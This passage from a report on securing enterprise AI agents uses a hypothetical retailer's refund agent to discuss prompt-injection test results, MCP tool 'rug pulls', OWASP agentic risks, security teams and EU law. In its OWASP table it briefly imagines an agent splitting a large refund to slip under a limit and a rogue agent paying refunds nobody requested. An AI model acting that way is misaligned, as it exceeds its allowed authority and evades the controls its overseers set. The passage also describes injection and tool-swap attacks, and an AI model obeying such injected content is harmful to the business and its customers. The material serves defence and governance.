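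Upgrading an agent doesn't always make it safer. *ASEval* (2026) reran the same tests after OpenClaw's developers tightened its isolation and began labelling tool output as untrusted. Results improved by four percentage points with one model. With another they didn't improve, and they got slightly worse when the attacker had two or three tries. A new model can also make an agent safer. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a Gray Swan test in which the attack success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. In 129 browser scenarios, no attack worked on Opus 5, which by the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 2.3% on the success rate.

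A model that resists attacks in one setting may not resist them in another. VentureBeat reported that 200 attacks on the older Claude Opus 4.6 all failed in a coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, 17.8% of first attempts succeeded without extra safeguards. So if the retailer replaces the refund agent's order database tool with one that clicks through a website, it should test the agent again from scratch.

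Remote tools change even more often than models. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, examined the release histories of 515 MCP servers and found that developers had modified or dropped 54.6% of the original tools by the latest version. They then had a language model alter servers in similar ways and gave agents the same tasks. Performance fell by 13.7% with GPT-5.4 and 14.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, mostly because the agents planned or reasoned badly about the changed tools. The study measured usefulness rather than security, but an agent that misunderstands its payment tool can lose money even when no one is attacking it.

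A malicious owner of an MCP server can pass a security review with harmless tool descriptions and then replace them with malicious ones. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, calls this a "rug pull". Programs that use MCP don't warn their users when the descriptions change. A list of allowed tools won't necessarily help, because the altered tool can keep its old name.

Pinning a remote tool's version doesn't guarantee that its behaviour will stay the same. *ProbeID* (2026) followed remote tools for 77 days and found that some services' behaviour drifted while their pinned versions showed no change. It also tested a defence that sends a tool a few known requests before an agent uses it and compares the answers with those from the original review. When a server changed its behaviour after approval, the defence cut the share of corrupted tool calls from 6.3% to 1.7%.

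The retailer's pipeline should therefore rerun the attack tests whenever the model, harness, instructions, permissions or tool descriptions change, and it should send test requests to remote tools every day. The builders can write these tests once, but the daily checks become part of operations because they run while the agent is live. If a payment tool fails one at two in the morning, somebody has to decide whether to switch the agent off.

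### Sorting OWASP's ten risks

*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduced ten risks and linked most of them to real incidents. The list gives a rough idea of how much a pipeline can catch, but it doesn't sort the risks by when a company can detect them. The grouping below is this report's own and puts each risk in the earliest group where a careful company could expect to see it.

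| Earliest point at which it is visible | OWASP risk | How it could affect the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| In code or configuration | Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03) | Its shared credential can alter every order |
| In code or configuration | Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities (ASI04) | Builders connect an MCP server from an unknown publisher |
| In code or configuration | Unexpected code execution (ASI05) | Someone adds a tool that runs code outside a sandbox |
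| In code or configuration | Insecure inter-agent communication (ASI07) | The delivery agent accepts case notes without checking where they came from |
| In tests, but only statistically | Agent goal hijack (ASI01) | White text in an email redirects it |
| In tests, but only statistically | Tool misuse and exploitation (ASI02) | It splits a large refund into small ones to stay under a limit |
| In tests, but only statistically | Memory and context poisoning (ASI06) | A false note about a customer affects later refunds |
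| In tests, but only statistically | Human-agent trust exploitation (ASI09) | A persuasive explanation gets a clerk to approve a theft |
| Only in operation | Cascading failures (ASI08) | One false case note sends couriers to hundreds of homes |
| Only in operation | Rogue agents (ASI10) | It gradually starts paying refunds that nobody asked for |

Several of these placements are debatable. It may be possible to test for trust exploitation before release. Anthropic did something similar when it showed paid testers a dangerous request and counted how many refused it, and the retailer could try the same with its clerks. Cascading failures could go in the middle group if a company had a realistic copy of all its agents working together, though few companies are likely to have one.

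Supply chain risk is the hardest to classify. A reviewer can spot an unknown publisher in the configuration but can't foresee that a trusted publisher will change a tool next month. Sotiropoulos and colleagues give the example of an attack through GitHub's MCP server, which required a malicious bug report but no tampering with the server. Teams look for this kind of weakness with attack tests rather than a configuration review.

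Eight of the ten risks in this sorting can show up before release, but builders can find, fix and confirm as fixed only the four in the first group. Even for those four, a builder may need the platform team to change a credential. For the next four, a test can show that an attack is rare but not that it is impossible. These limits weaken the case for leaving most of the work to builders. Microsoft describes controls that address tool misuse, supply chain flaws and rogue agents both before and after release.

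The ten risks also aren't equally common or costly, so the retailer can't use a count of categories to estimate what share of its losses a pipeline would prevent. The missing tool list, the shared credential and the unlimited refunds are visible in the refund agent's configuration, and a good pipeline should catch them before release. It would probably have missed the theft through the warehouse, which required two agents.

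## Organisational barriers between builders and security teams

A good pipeline can flag the refund agent's missing payment limit, but somebody still has to put off other work to add one. Companies had this problem long before they had agents. *Challenges and solutions when adopting DevSecOps* (Rajapakse, Zahedi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 54 studies of ordinary software and found 21 obstacles. Most of that research was about tools, with less on problems between people, even though the reviewers considered those problems critical to whether DevSecOps works.

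### Credit for launching, blame for incidents

Suppose the refund agent saves the retailer $20,000 a month in staff time and has a 2% chance each month of letting a thief take $100,000. The expected loss is $2,000 a month, so the retailer gains by running the agent. A security manager who gets no credit for the savings and most of the blame for a theft still has a good reason to hold it back. The builders have the opposite bias. If adding an approval step delays the launch by a month, everyone can see the lost $20,000, but the builders get no credit if the step later prevents a theft.

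*Challenges in Developing Secure Software* (Mattukat, Langstrof and Lichter, 2025) reports interviews with 19 managers, architects and developers at 12 software companies in Germany. Participants mentioned the complexity of security most often, 12 times. Among organisational problems, they mentioned cost seven times, extra workload six times and conflicts with other priorities five times. One manager said that customers never dare to say they don't need security, but that features often take priority over it. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, so the counts don't measure how common each problem is beyond this group.

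Besides money and time, developers' attitudes towards security can be a barrier. In the studies that Rajapakse and colleagues reviewed, some developers felt that security staff judged their work and took away their autonomy. One developer said that "nobody wants to take responsibility for security because it adds nothing".

These incentives predate agents, but agents make them worse because companies often deploy them before setting rules for their use. *Demystifying AI Security Posture Management* (chrisjeffreyuk, 2025), a post on a Microsoft blog, describes companies that let staff build agents before they had policies in place, and then had to assess agents already in use. By that point customer service already has its savings, and the security team can only propose changes that reduce them. The retailer could reduce the conflict by charging stolen refunds to customer service's budget,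 so that the department that gets the savings also pays for the thefts.

### One specialist for 75 developers

People in the industry often say that companies have one security specialist for every hundred developers. The figure may come from a mailing-list post, *Positive impact of an SSG* (Migues, 2009), which reported a little under 100 developers and testers for each member of a central software security group. The data came from a few large organisations, and Migues expected that smaller ones might differ.

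A better figure comes from the same research project, the Building Security In Maturity Model (BSIMM), which records what companies do about software security. The *BSIMM14 Report* (2023), published by Black Duck, which sells security testing, covers 130 firms with about 3,600 central specialists, 270,000 developers and 97,000 applications, or about 75 developers and 27 applications per specialist. These firms all chose to measure their security programmes, so the average company probably has fewer specialists per developer.

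The ratio makes a poor target, though. The lowest-scoring fifth of firms had 3.8 specialists per 100 developers, or about one for every 26, which is much higher than the overall figure. Some of these firms may be small, since a single specialist among 20 developers produces a high ratio. The score also counts security activities, and a firm can do many of those and still have insecure software.

Specialists were already scarce before agents, and counts of developers leave out makers. If the retailer has one specialist for 75 developers, and 60 people in customer service and the warehouse start building agents, the specialist has 135 builders to look after. Microsoft's *Cyber Pulse* reports that over 80% of Fortune 500 companies had active agents built with its low-code or no-code tools in November 2025. A company could qualify with one agent that acted once in 28 days, so the figure measures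 how widely these tools have spread but not how heavily companies use them.

Agents also produce more work for people to check. Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026), in *Agentic AI in Industry*, interviewed 16 practitioners at 12 companies that use AI to develop software. The companies still trusted human review as their check, but keeping up became harder as the agents' output grew. One company in a safety-regulated industry required two people to review code. These agents wrote and reviewed software and didn't serve customers, but a specialist who reviews AI-written code has less time for the refund agent.

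### Separate budgets and different meanings

The security team often pays to find weaknesses that the builders have to fix. In December 2025, according to chrisjeffreyuk, Microsoft's posture checks for AI came only with a plan that cost $5.11 per resource per month. Covering 300 resources would have cost the security team $18,396 a year. Builders would still have had to make the repairs, and the security team doesn't control their time, so it can spend more on scanners without getting more weaknesses fixed.

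The tools were also separate until Microsoft brought its checks on Foundry and Copilot Studio agents together in Agent 365. Tools designed for security specialists can still be hard for builders to use, which is an older problem. Rajapakse and colleagues found that security tools often needed expert configuration and their documentation often left out the settings that give a program the fewest permissions.

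Some organisations restrict information sharing by policy. An architect told Mattukat and colleagues about a customer that gave information only to people who strictly needed it, so teams that had found good security practices didn't properly share them.

Differences in vocabulary cause failures that are harder to notice. Suppose the security lead asks whether the refund agent can pay more than $200, and the lead builder says it can't. The builder means that the agent's instructions forbid it, but the security lead thinks the payment system will block it. Neither notices the misunderstanding, and an attacker's email can still get the agent to pay $4,000. Eykholt and colleagues observe that developers often delegate security to the model through ambiguous prompts, so this misunderstanding is probably common. It is also fairly new, because programmers who say that ordinary software can't do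 something rarely mean that it has been instructed not to.

Training could help, but the skills gap starts in universities, which tend to teach software engineering and software security separately, according to one study in Rajapakse and colleagues' review. Another study in the review argues that companies are unlikely ever to find enough people with both skills, and recommends simplifying the security work until ordinary developers can do it. Security teams also lack knowledge of developers' work, which is why *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* (2022) suggests that large organisations might put someone who knows DevOps inside the security team.

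Security rules can also require things that an agent's builders can't supply. A manager at a car company told Mattukat and colleagues that people there tried to do everything in the cloud as they had on their own servers, which was sometimes impossible. Agents make this problem harder. At one safety-regulated company in Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues' study, an experimental group of agents could assess risks and write up requirements. But safety work required documented limits on a tool's behaviour, and the company couldn't document limits for a system that might act differently each time. Builders and reviewers who work well together can still be unable to meet such a requirement.

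### Makers and the ten misconfigurations

DevSecOps mostly doesn't reach a customer-service manager who assembled a refund agent from menus, because the manager has no repository or pipeline and may not understand a security warning. An architect at a financial company described 2,000 pages of security guidelines to Mattukat and colleagues. Professional developers struggle with guidelines that long, and the manager seems unlikely to open them.

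In February 2026 Microsoft published a list of ten common misconfigurations in agents made with Copilot Studio, which begins with the example of a help-desk agent. Someone in the support team connects the agent to a company database through MCP so that it can give better answers, then decides that it doesn't need a login because only colleagues will use it. No reviewer checks the agent or warns its maker, and the security team rarely gets a signal when such an agent appears. According to Microsoft, this simple agent has more than half of the ten problems.

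Microsoft doesn't say who should have prevented each problem, but the fixes it recommends suggest an answer.

| Who could best have prevented it | Misconfiguration | What would have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Platform administrator | Agent shared with the whole company or large groups | A limit on sharing |
| Platform administrator | No login required | A policy that requires one |
| Platform administrator | Direct web requests to risky addresses | A policy that confines such requests to development |
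| Platform administrator | Emails that could carry data to outsiders | Restrictions on the email tool |
| Platform administrator | Agent runs with the maker's own credentials | A restriction on maker-provided credentials |
| Platform administrator | MCP tools that nobody reviews or maintains | Approval of each MCP connection |
| Maker | Passwords or keys written into the agent | Keeping them in a secure store |
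| Maker | No instructions for an agent that plans its own steps | Writing clear instructions |
| Whoever keeps the inventory | Dormant agents, connections or actions | Regular review and removal |
| Whoever keeps the inventory | Agents whose owner has left | A new owner, or retirement |

A careful maker could also have avoided most of the six risks assigned here to the administrator. They go to the administrator because a policy works even when the maker has never heard of the danger. For example, a manager might run an agent on their own credentials to get a test working, and then everyone who uses the agent acts with the manager's permissions. A seasonal clerk allowed to refund up to $50 could use it to refund thousands. Copilot Studio warns makers who choose this setting, but the warning helps only if the manager understands it, while a ban works regardless.

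A ban can be too blunt, though. Blocking outside email would protect the help-desk agent and make the refund agent useless.

It's also unclear how many of these mistakes are the maker's. Microsoft says authentication is on by default, but also lists being "left in its default state" as one reason an agent ends up without it. It says tools use the end user's credentials by default, but elsewhere says certain tools default to the maker's. A maker who accepts an unsafe default has made a much smaller mistake than one who turns off a safe one, so a company should test the defaults in its own version before blaming anyone.

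Microsoft reports seeing these problems repeatedly in real companies, but doesn't say how many agents had each one. Six of the ten rows are for administrators, but the share of exposures that administrators could prevent may not be 60%. Oversharing alone might be more common than the other nine problems combined, or it might be rare.

Employees have built spreadsheets and small databases without the IT department for decades, but the agents these makers can now build may read a stranger's email and then send the stranger money. Research has not yet adequately covered this change. Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues studied software development at companies, as did *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (Sun and Staron, 2026), which drew on work with ten senior experts at four companies. Some of those companies kept shared instructions for their AI tools under version control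 and had engineers check the output. Both practices are easy for people who already work with repositories and code review, but most makers don't.

### Agents whose owner has gone

Suppose the manager who built the refund agent moves to marketing in March. The agent keeps working, so nobody thinks about it. In June a vendor changes the payment tool, and the resulting security finding goes to the manager, who no longer has time for refunds and may no longer have access to the agent.

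Microsoft supplies database queries that look for neglected agents. One finds agents whose owners' accounts are disabled, and another finds published agents that nobody has used for 30 days. Both would miss the refund agent, because the manager still has an account and customers write in every day. Busy agents with absent owners, like this one, are probably the most dangerous kind.

Unused agents also matter because anyone who can reach a published agent can still call it. The agent may hold connections set up under earlier rules.

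Companies have always had abandoned scripts that ran under a former employee's account. People can now create agents more easily than they could write those scripts, and an agent can keep running with little input from its owner. An agent may never have had a real owner if the system filled in its sponsor field automatically. The retailer could deal with most of this when people change jobs. Its personnel system could prompt a departing manager to name a new owner for each agent, and assign the agent to the head of the department if the manager doesn't. Administrators can also quarantine an ownerless agent, which is sensible if nobody uses it but disruptive if it handles 200 emails a day.

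### Security champions

The most popular remedy for these barriers is the security champion, a developer who takes an interest in security, helps colleagues with it and passes harder problems to the central team. The firms in Black Duck's 2023 study had about 7,500 champions, or one for every 36 developers. A champion already knows the builders' terms and attends their meetings, so the company gets some of the benefits of having a security specialist in each team without hiring more specialists.

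A security champions programme still takes up staff time. OWASP's case study *Security Champions* covers four years at a company with more than 15 development teams. At first each team leader appointed a champion, who had to attend a two-hour meeting every week and do homework. For 15 champions, the meetings alone would take 30 hours of staff time a week. Within a few weeks many had stopped coming. They found the material overwhelming, and some had never been very interested in security.

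The organiser then made the scheme voluntary and replaced the lectures with workshops every two weeks. Only about half of the original champions returned, so some teams had no champion. Letting champions take over some of the approvals that projects needed from the central team solved this where appeals to duty had not, because a team with a champion could avoid delays. Most teams then wanted one, and the scheme eventually had more members than there were teams.

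This is the most useful detail in the research on champions because it shows a company changing the incentive and getting a different result. However, a champion who approves the refund agent's release is approving the work of close colleagues, so the review loses some of the independence that made central review attractive. The retailer could let champions approve changes to wording and leave changes to permissions with the central team. The person who ran the scheme wrote the case study, which includes no counts of weaknesses from before and after the scheme.

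Larger studies don't settle whether champions make software safer. In Black Duck's data, firms with champions score higher, but older security programmes also score higher and are more likely to have champions. Black Duck admits it can't tell cause from effect. Its report is also inconsistent about the size of the gap. In one place, over 80% of the top-scoring group have champions, against 20% of the lowest, and in another the figures are 88% and 38%. *Establishing a Security Champion in Agile Software Teams* (Aalvik, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues, 2023), which reviews research on the subject, is based on just 11 studies.

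*Facilitating Security Champions in software projects* surveyed 73 security champions at a large Norwegian software company and interviewed 11 people. It found problems with onboarding, communication and training. Champions who volunteered also had different motives and tasks from those who were appointed. Speakers quoted in *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* warned that champions must know when a problem is beyond their ability.

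Makers are the obvious gap, since the customer-service department may have no developer to appoint. The retailer could train an enthusiastic maker instead, but two hours of lectures a week would probably work even less well there. Short advice given when a maker faces a risky choice seems more promising. Black Duck reports that firms with mature programmes are moving from classroom sessions to guidance built into their developers' everyday tools.

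### Embedded engineers and joint groups

An embedded security engineer is a full specialist who works inside a product team. They can spot the misunderstanding about the $200 limit on the day it happens and fix the credential instead of filing a report.

Putting a security specialist in every development team is expensive. If 75 developers work in teams of eight, there are about nine teams. A company with one specialist would have to hire eight more, which would cost $1.2 million a year at $150,000 each. The company in OWASP's case study started its champions scheme partly because it couldn't put a specialist in every team.

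The evidence that embedding security engineers in development teams works is mostly opinion, not measurement. One speaker in *Collaborative Application Security Testing for DevSecOps* recommended mixed teams for cases where developers wouldn't take ownership of security and nobody knew who was responsible for it. A manager at a large software firm told Mattukat and colleagues that the firm had no security expert and would probably benefit from a full-time one in the team. An embedded engineer may also become as reluctant as the rest of the team to miss its deadlines. Lending a specialist to the refund team for the two weeks before launch would cost less than embedding one, and the specialist would still answer to the CISO.

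A joint agent-security group would bring together builders, security staff, the platform team and the departments that use the agents. It would be most useful for problems that no single team owns. For example, if customer service and the warehouse both attended, someone might mention that the delivery agent reads the refund agent's notes. Meeting for an hour a week would take six people a combined 300 hours or so a year, which is modest.

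Microsoft recommends bringing these groups together, and some of the studies that Rajapakse and colleagues reviewed recommend mixed teams for ordinary software. There is very little evidence on whether such a group makes agents safer, and it points slightly against a permanent separate body. According to Black Duck's summary of its *BSIMM16 Report* (2026), which covers 111 organisations, leading firms are adding AI to their existing security programmes instead of treating it separately. However, this mostly concerns AI-assisted development, and a firm whose existing programme covers only developers would still leave out its makers.

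A joint group can also fail when everyone shares a decision and no one has to make it. Closer cooperation also creates a security risk. Rajapakse and colleagues describe a study of two industrial release pipelines in which most team members could change the configuration, and their lack of security knowledge put it at risk. The group should limit permissions even as it shares information freely.

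### Tiers of review

Tiers match the amount of review to the risk, which saves specialists' time, but they can go wrong when builders treat the tier as an exam to pass. *Putting a Face to Software Security Champions*, from the industry group SAFECode, describes a member company that required more tests for riskier software. One of its teams scanned its program once, at the end, passed, and shipped it with serious unreported flaws. The company's rule was right, but the team hadn't understood its purpose. The process improved only after the team gained a security champion, who assessed the risks and helped it choose better components.

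Heavy review can also clash with how a company works. Visma, a Norwegian software company, lets its teams manage themselves. *Empowerment of Security Engineers through Security Chartering in Visma* (Iovan, Cruzes and Johansen, 2020) reports that the company decided a compliance-driven security programme wouldn't be the best fit.

For makers, the platform can enforce the tiers, so they don't have to read a policy. The retailer could let any employee build an agent in an environment where it can't email anyone outside the company and its maker can share it with at most five colleagues. Copilot Studio lets administrators set numerical sharing limits like this. A maker who wants to exceed the limits has to submit a request, which triggers the review. The security team then learns about the help-desk agent before the whole company can use it.

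The platform team has to set this up, and the security team has to answer requests promptly, or makers can go elsewhere. *Cyber Pulse* reports that 29% of employees have used unsanctioned agents for work, although the figure comes from a survey of data security professionals, who may not know what their colleagues are doing. The limits also have to cover changes after approval. If the help-desk agent passes its review in May and its maker connects it to the payroll database in July, it belongs in a higher tier, and the platform should block the new connection until someone has reviewed it.

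## Who answers in law when an agent is compromised

If an attacker uses the refund agent to steal 10,000 customers' addresses, the retailer can't satisfy a regulator by pointing to the lead builder's name in its duty table. The law mostly doesn't settle whether builders or security staff are responsible. If the retailer does business in the European Union, which has some of the most detailed rules, the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the NIS2 directive put duties on the company, and NIS2 also puts some on the people who run it.

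### The AI Act

The AI Act gives security duties to an AI system's provider and its deployer. *Article 17* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition of a provider as a party that develops a system, or has someone develop it, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The retailer is both because it built the refund agent and uses it.

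These security duties cover only high-risk systems. National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the high-risk areas. Handling refunds isn't on that list, so the refund agent probably isn't covered. In May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026).

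The duties aren't in force yet either. In July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most systems that companies release before those dates are exempt unless their designs later change significantly. It isn't clear whether replacing an agent's model would count as a significant change.

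A maker could turn an ordinary agent into a high-risk one without noticing, for example if someone in HR sets up the company's general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants. Under the amended Act, as copied in EduVerse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, a company that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original vendor stops being the provider of that system. It normally has to help the new provider, unless it clearly specified beforehand that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

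Once the duties apply, high-risk systems will have to resist outsiders who try to "alter their use, outputs or performance", according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. Prompt injection fits that description, although the article doesn't use the term. The Act requires an "appropriate" level of security, which providers may be able to meet even if David C is right that nobody can eliminate prompt injection.

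The Act's rules on quality management come closest to addressing the retailer's internal argument. Under the European Commission's *Article 17*, a provider of a high-risk system must write an "accountability framework" that sets out the responsibilities of management and other staff for testing, risk management, incident reporting and other matters. The provider must therefore divide these duties in writing, but it can assign testing to builders or to a central team.

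Deployers get similar freedom. They must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, but the European Commission's *Article 26* preserves their "freedom to organise" their own resources. A clerk who has to approve refunds but can't reject them wouldn't have the necessary authority. Deployers must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and stop using it if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk.

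Providers also need written agreements with the companies that supply their models and tools. This requirement gives a smaller company some help getting information from a large vendor. But it exempts most free, open-source tools, so the makers of an open-source MCP server wouldn't have to sign an agreement.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to hardware and software that can connect to another device or network. McCann FitzGerald's *Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the law covers products "made available on the EU market", so whether it applies to the retailer's agent depends heavily on whether the retailer sells it.

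Part of this law is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, along with severe security incidents. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* sets out the deadlines:

- an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the problem
- a full notification within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a corrective measure becoming available for an exploited flaw, or within a month for a severe incident

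The first two deadlines work as well for a hijacked agent as for an ordinary bug. The third is harder to apply to prompt injection, because there may never be a complete fix. A refund limit would probably count as a corrective measure, even though an attacker could still fool the agent.

The other duties start on 11 December 2027, according to Skadden's *Get Ready* (2026). They include designing products securely and handling vulnerabilities after release. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* explains that manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities only during the support period, but that the duty to report continues after support ends and applies to products of any age. NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) is less precise, saying that manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities throughout a product's operational life.

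A manufacturer that has 24 hours to send a warning needs someone on duty who can recognise an attack and someone with authority to report it. That favours a central incident team, but the law doesn't require one, and a small software company could meet the deadline with developers who take turns on call.

### Management's duties under NIS2

NIS2 is an EU directive on the security of organisations that matter to the economy and society. According to European Sources Online, it mainly covers medium and large organisations in sectors that lawmakers considered critical. A shop that sells its own kettles online probably isn't covered. If it also lets other traders sell through its website, it may count as an online marketplace, which the directive does cover.

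The European Union requires these organisations to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, including access control, vulnerability handling and checks on suppliers. The retailer's shared credential would be hard to defend under the access control requirement, but the directive doesn't specify whether builders, the platform team or the CISO should replace it.

It does require an organisation's management body to approve the measures, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training so that its members can judge the risks. Member states must make it possible to hold that body liable if the organisation breaks the rules on security measures. A board that makes developers responsible for security and never asks about it again would be failing in its own duty of oversight.

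For "important" entities, which include online marketplaces, the maximum fine must be at least €7 million or 1.4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. If the retailer had a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum would be at least €14 million. For "essential" entities, which tend to be larger and in more critical sectors, the figures are €10 million and 2%. If an essential entity ignores a regulator's deadline to fix its security, the regulator can also ask for a temporary ban on its chief executive holding a management role.

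Because NIS2 is a directive, each country has to write it into national law. The deadline was October 2024, and many countries missed it. Addleshaw Goddard notes that the form of managers' liability depends on those national laws, so two companies with identical agents could face different rules in different countries. The reporting rules may also change under another EU package on data and cybersecurity, which Freshfields expects to be agreed in the first half of 2027.

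### Using the refund agent and selling it

The retailer's legal position changes if it starts selling the refund agent to other shops. The EU's general data protection law, the oldest in the table, probably matters most for the refund agent because it applies to any company that handles customers' names and addresses.

| Law | If the retailer only uses the agent | If it sells the agent to other shops |
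|---|---|---|
| AI Act | It is both provider and deployer, but the agent probably isn't high-risk | It is the provider and each buyer is a deployer, but the agent still probably isn't high-risk |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No manufacturer's duties, because it isn't putting the agent on the market | Manufacturer's duties if it sells the agent as software, though a purely hosted service may fall outside |
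| NIS2 | Duties only if the retailer itself is in a covered sector | The same, but buyers in covered sectors must check its security |
| Data protection law | It must protect customers' data and usually report a leak within 72 hours | Each buyer answers for its own customers' data, and the retailer has duties too if it handles that data |

Selling the agent therefore gives the retailer more work, even if the code stays the same. The retailer has to tell the authorities when attackers exploit a flaw in a copy that another shop runs, and from December 2027 it will also have to handle vulnerabilities for as long as it supports the product. A customer-service manager who built the agent from menus could hardly do that alone. To sell the agent, the retailer would need professional developers and a permanent security contact, whatever it had decided about internal agents.

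In every cell, the duty falls on a company. If the refund agent leaks addresses, the regulator will fine the retailer, which must then work out whether the builders or the security team should have prevented the leak.

### Official guidance

Guidance from government agencies can be more specific than law because most of it is voluntary. The 2023 *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) advises organisations to document who is responsible for managing AI risks and to have executive leadership take responsibility for decisions about them. It doesn't divide the work between builders and security staff.

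In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its general catalogue of security controls to AI, including versions for single agents and for several agents working together. Many of the catalogue's controls leave the responsible role blank for each organisation to fill in.

The British government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) addresses developers, system operators and data custodians separately. The retailer would be all three, so it would have the same difficulty as it had with the voluntary responsibility schemes. The joint guidance on agents from Australia, the United States and their partners is also advice, with no penalties.

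NIST's 2018 *Risk Management Framework*, which US federal agencies follow for their computer systems, requires a senior "authorizing official" to formally accept a system's remaining risk before it goes live. This official typically controls the system's budget or runs the operations that depend on it. At the retailer, that sounds more like the head of customer service than the CISO. The framework predates today's agents and doesn't bind private companies, but it is an official precedent for giving the last of the five duties to the business.

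### The Uber and SolarWinds cases

Security chiefs worry that they will be personally liable for a breach, and two American cases have a lot to do with it.

In 2016 attackers stole data on about 57 million Uber customers and drivers. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, arranged to pay them $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who report flaws. The attackers signed agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. Sullivan hid the theft from the Federal Trade Commission, which was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach. In October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing that investigation and concealing a felony. The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the conviction in March 2025.

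In 2020 investigators discovered that Russian hackers had hidden malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, sued the company and its security chief, Tim Brown, in October 2023 for misleading investors about security. In July 2024 a judge dismissed most of the claims but let the SEC continue with one about a security statement on the company's website. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial.

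The Uber case shows that hiding a breach from investigators can be a crime. The SolarWinds case established much less, but the 2024 ruling suggests that a security chief can face a fraud claim over a false public description of the company's defences. Neither case establishes that a security chief must personally answer for a breach itself, because prosecutors never charged Sullivan with failing to prevent the theft and no court found Brown liable for anything.

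A similar case could arise with an agent if the retailer's CISO published a statement that a person approves every large refund, while knowing that the agent pays out $4,000 by itself. The statement would probably put the CISO at greater personal legal risk than the missing limit would. The SEC also relied on internal SolarWinds documents that described weaknesses, so the retailer's written risk acceptances could be used as evidence. The retailer should still write them, but whoever drafts its public statements should read them first.

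### Whether a CISO's authority matches the blame

Most CISOs will never be prosecuted, but they can easily lose their jobs. Erwin (2026) argues in *CISO Accountability Needs an Operating Model, Not a Liability Shield* that CISOs should answer for the risks within their remit, but that the teams that control the relevant systems, budgets and decisions must also be responsible. After an incident, a board should ask whether it gave the CISO the means to deal with the risk, and who accepted the risk if the company delayed acting. In TechTarget's *Unclear AI risk ownership could leave CISOs in familiar scapegoat role* (2026), experts make much the same case.

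Erwin is the CISO of Fastly, an internet infrastructure company, and so has a personal interest in the argument. In Fastly's survey, 73% of organisations said the CISO is ultimately accountable for a breach. They were evenly split on whether ownership was clear, with 43% saying yes and 43% saying no. Nearly all (94%) were changing their policies on CISO liability, but some of those changes only added legal protection, which, as Erwin points out, doesn't patch any systems.

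CISOs often don't control their companies' use of AI. *About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) describes a survey that asked CISOs which executive is primarily accountable for governing AI.

| Company revenue | CISOs who answered | CISO is accountable | Chief information officer is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | 26% | 20% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | 11% | 38% |
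| $10 billion or more | 73 | 7% | 18% |

The bottom row rests on only about five people (7% of 73). Between 15% and 19% of CISOs said that no single executive was accountable, and that share was similar at companies of every size. Hinton's figures and Fastly's come from different people answering different questions, so subtracting one from the other would be misleading. Together, though, they suggest that many CISOs would take the blame for a hijacked agent at a company where someone else is in charge of AI. Gaetano (2026), in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?*, found that other studies differed on whether the blame fell on the chief technology officer, the vendor or the board.

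One proposed solution is to appoint a new executive. Ryan Whelan of the consultancy Accenture says in *Every Company Now Needs An AI Risk Officer* (Alspach, 2026) that every organisation needs one fully empowered person to keep its use of AI in check. Giving that person full power is the difficult part, because an AI risk officer who can't delay a launch or move a builder's deadline would have the same problem as the CISO.

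Raghu Nandakumara of Illumio argues the opposite, that the business leader who approves an agent should own its risk. I think this is right about the decision to run an agent, but a business leader can accept only the risks that somebody has explained. Suppose that in March the CISO tells the head of customer service that the shared credential exposes every order, and asks for two weeks of the builders' time to replace it. The head of customer service postpones the work until January, and a thief uses the credential in December. By Erwin's test, the head of customer service should answer for the loss. If the CISO knew about the credential and never mentioned it, the CISO should answer for it instead. If the CISO asked the board for a scanner that would have found the credential and the board refused, the board should have to explain why.

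Regulators may not follow the same reasoning. NIS2 requires member states to ensure that people with authority to take decisions on an organisation's behalf, or to control it, can be held liable if they fail in their duty to make it comply. This clearly covers a chief executive and, depending on national law, might also cover a CISO who can veto any agent in the company. A CISO who gains the authority Erwin recommends could therefore take on legal risk that one who only advises would avoid.
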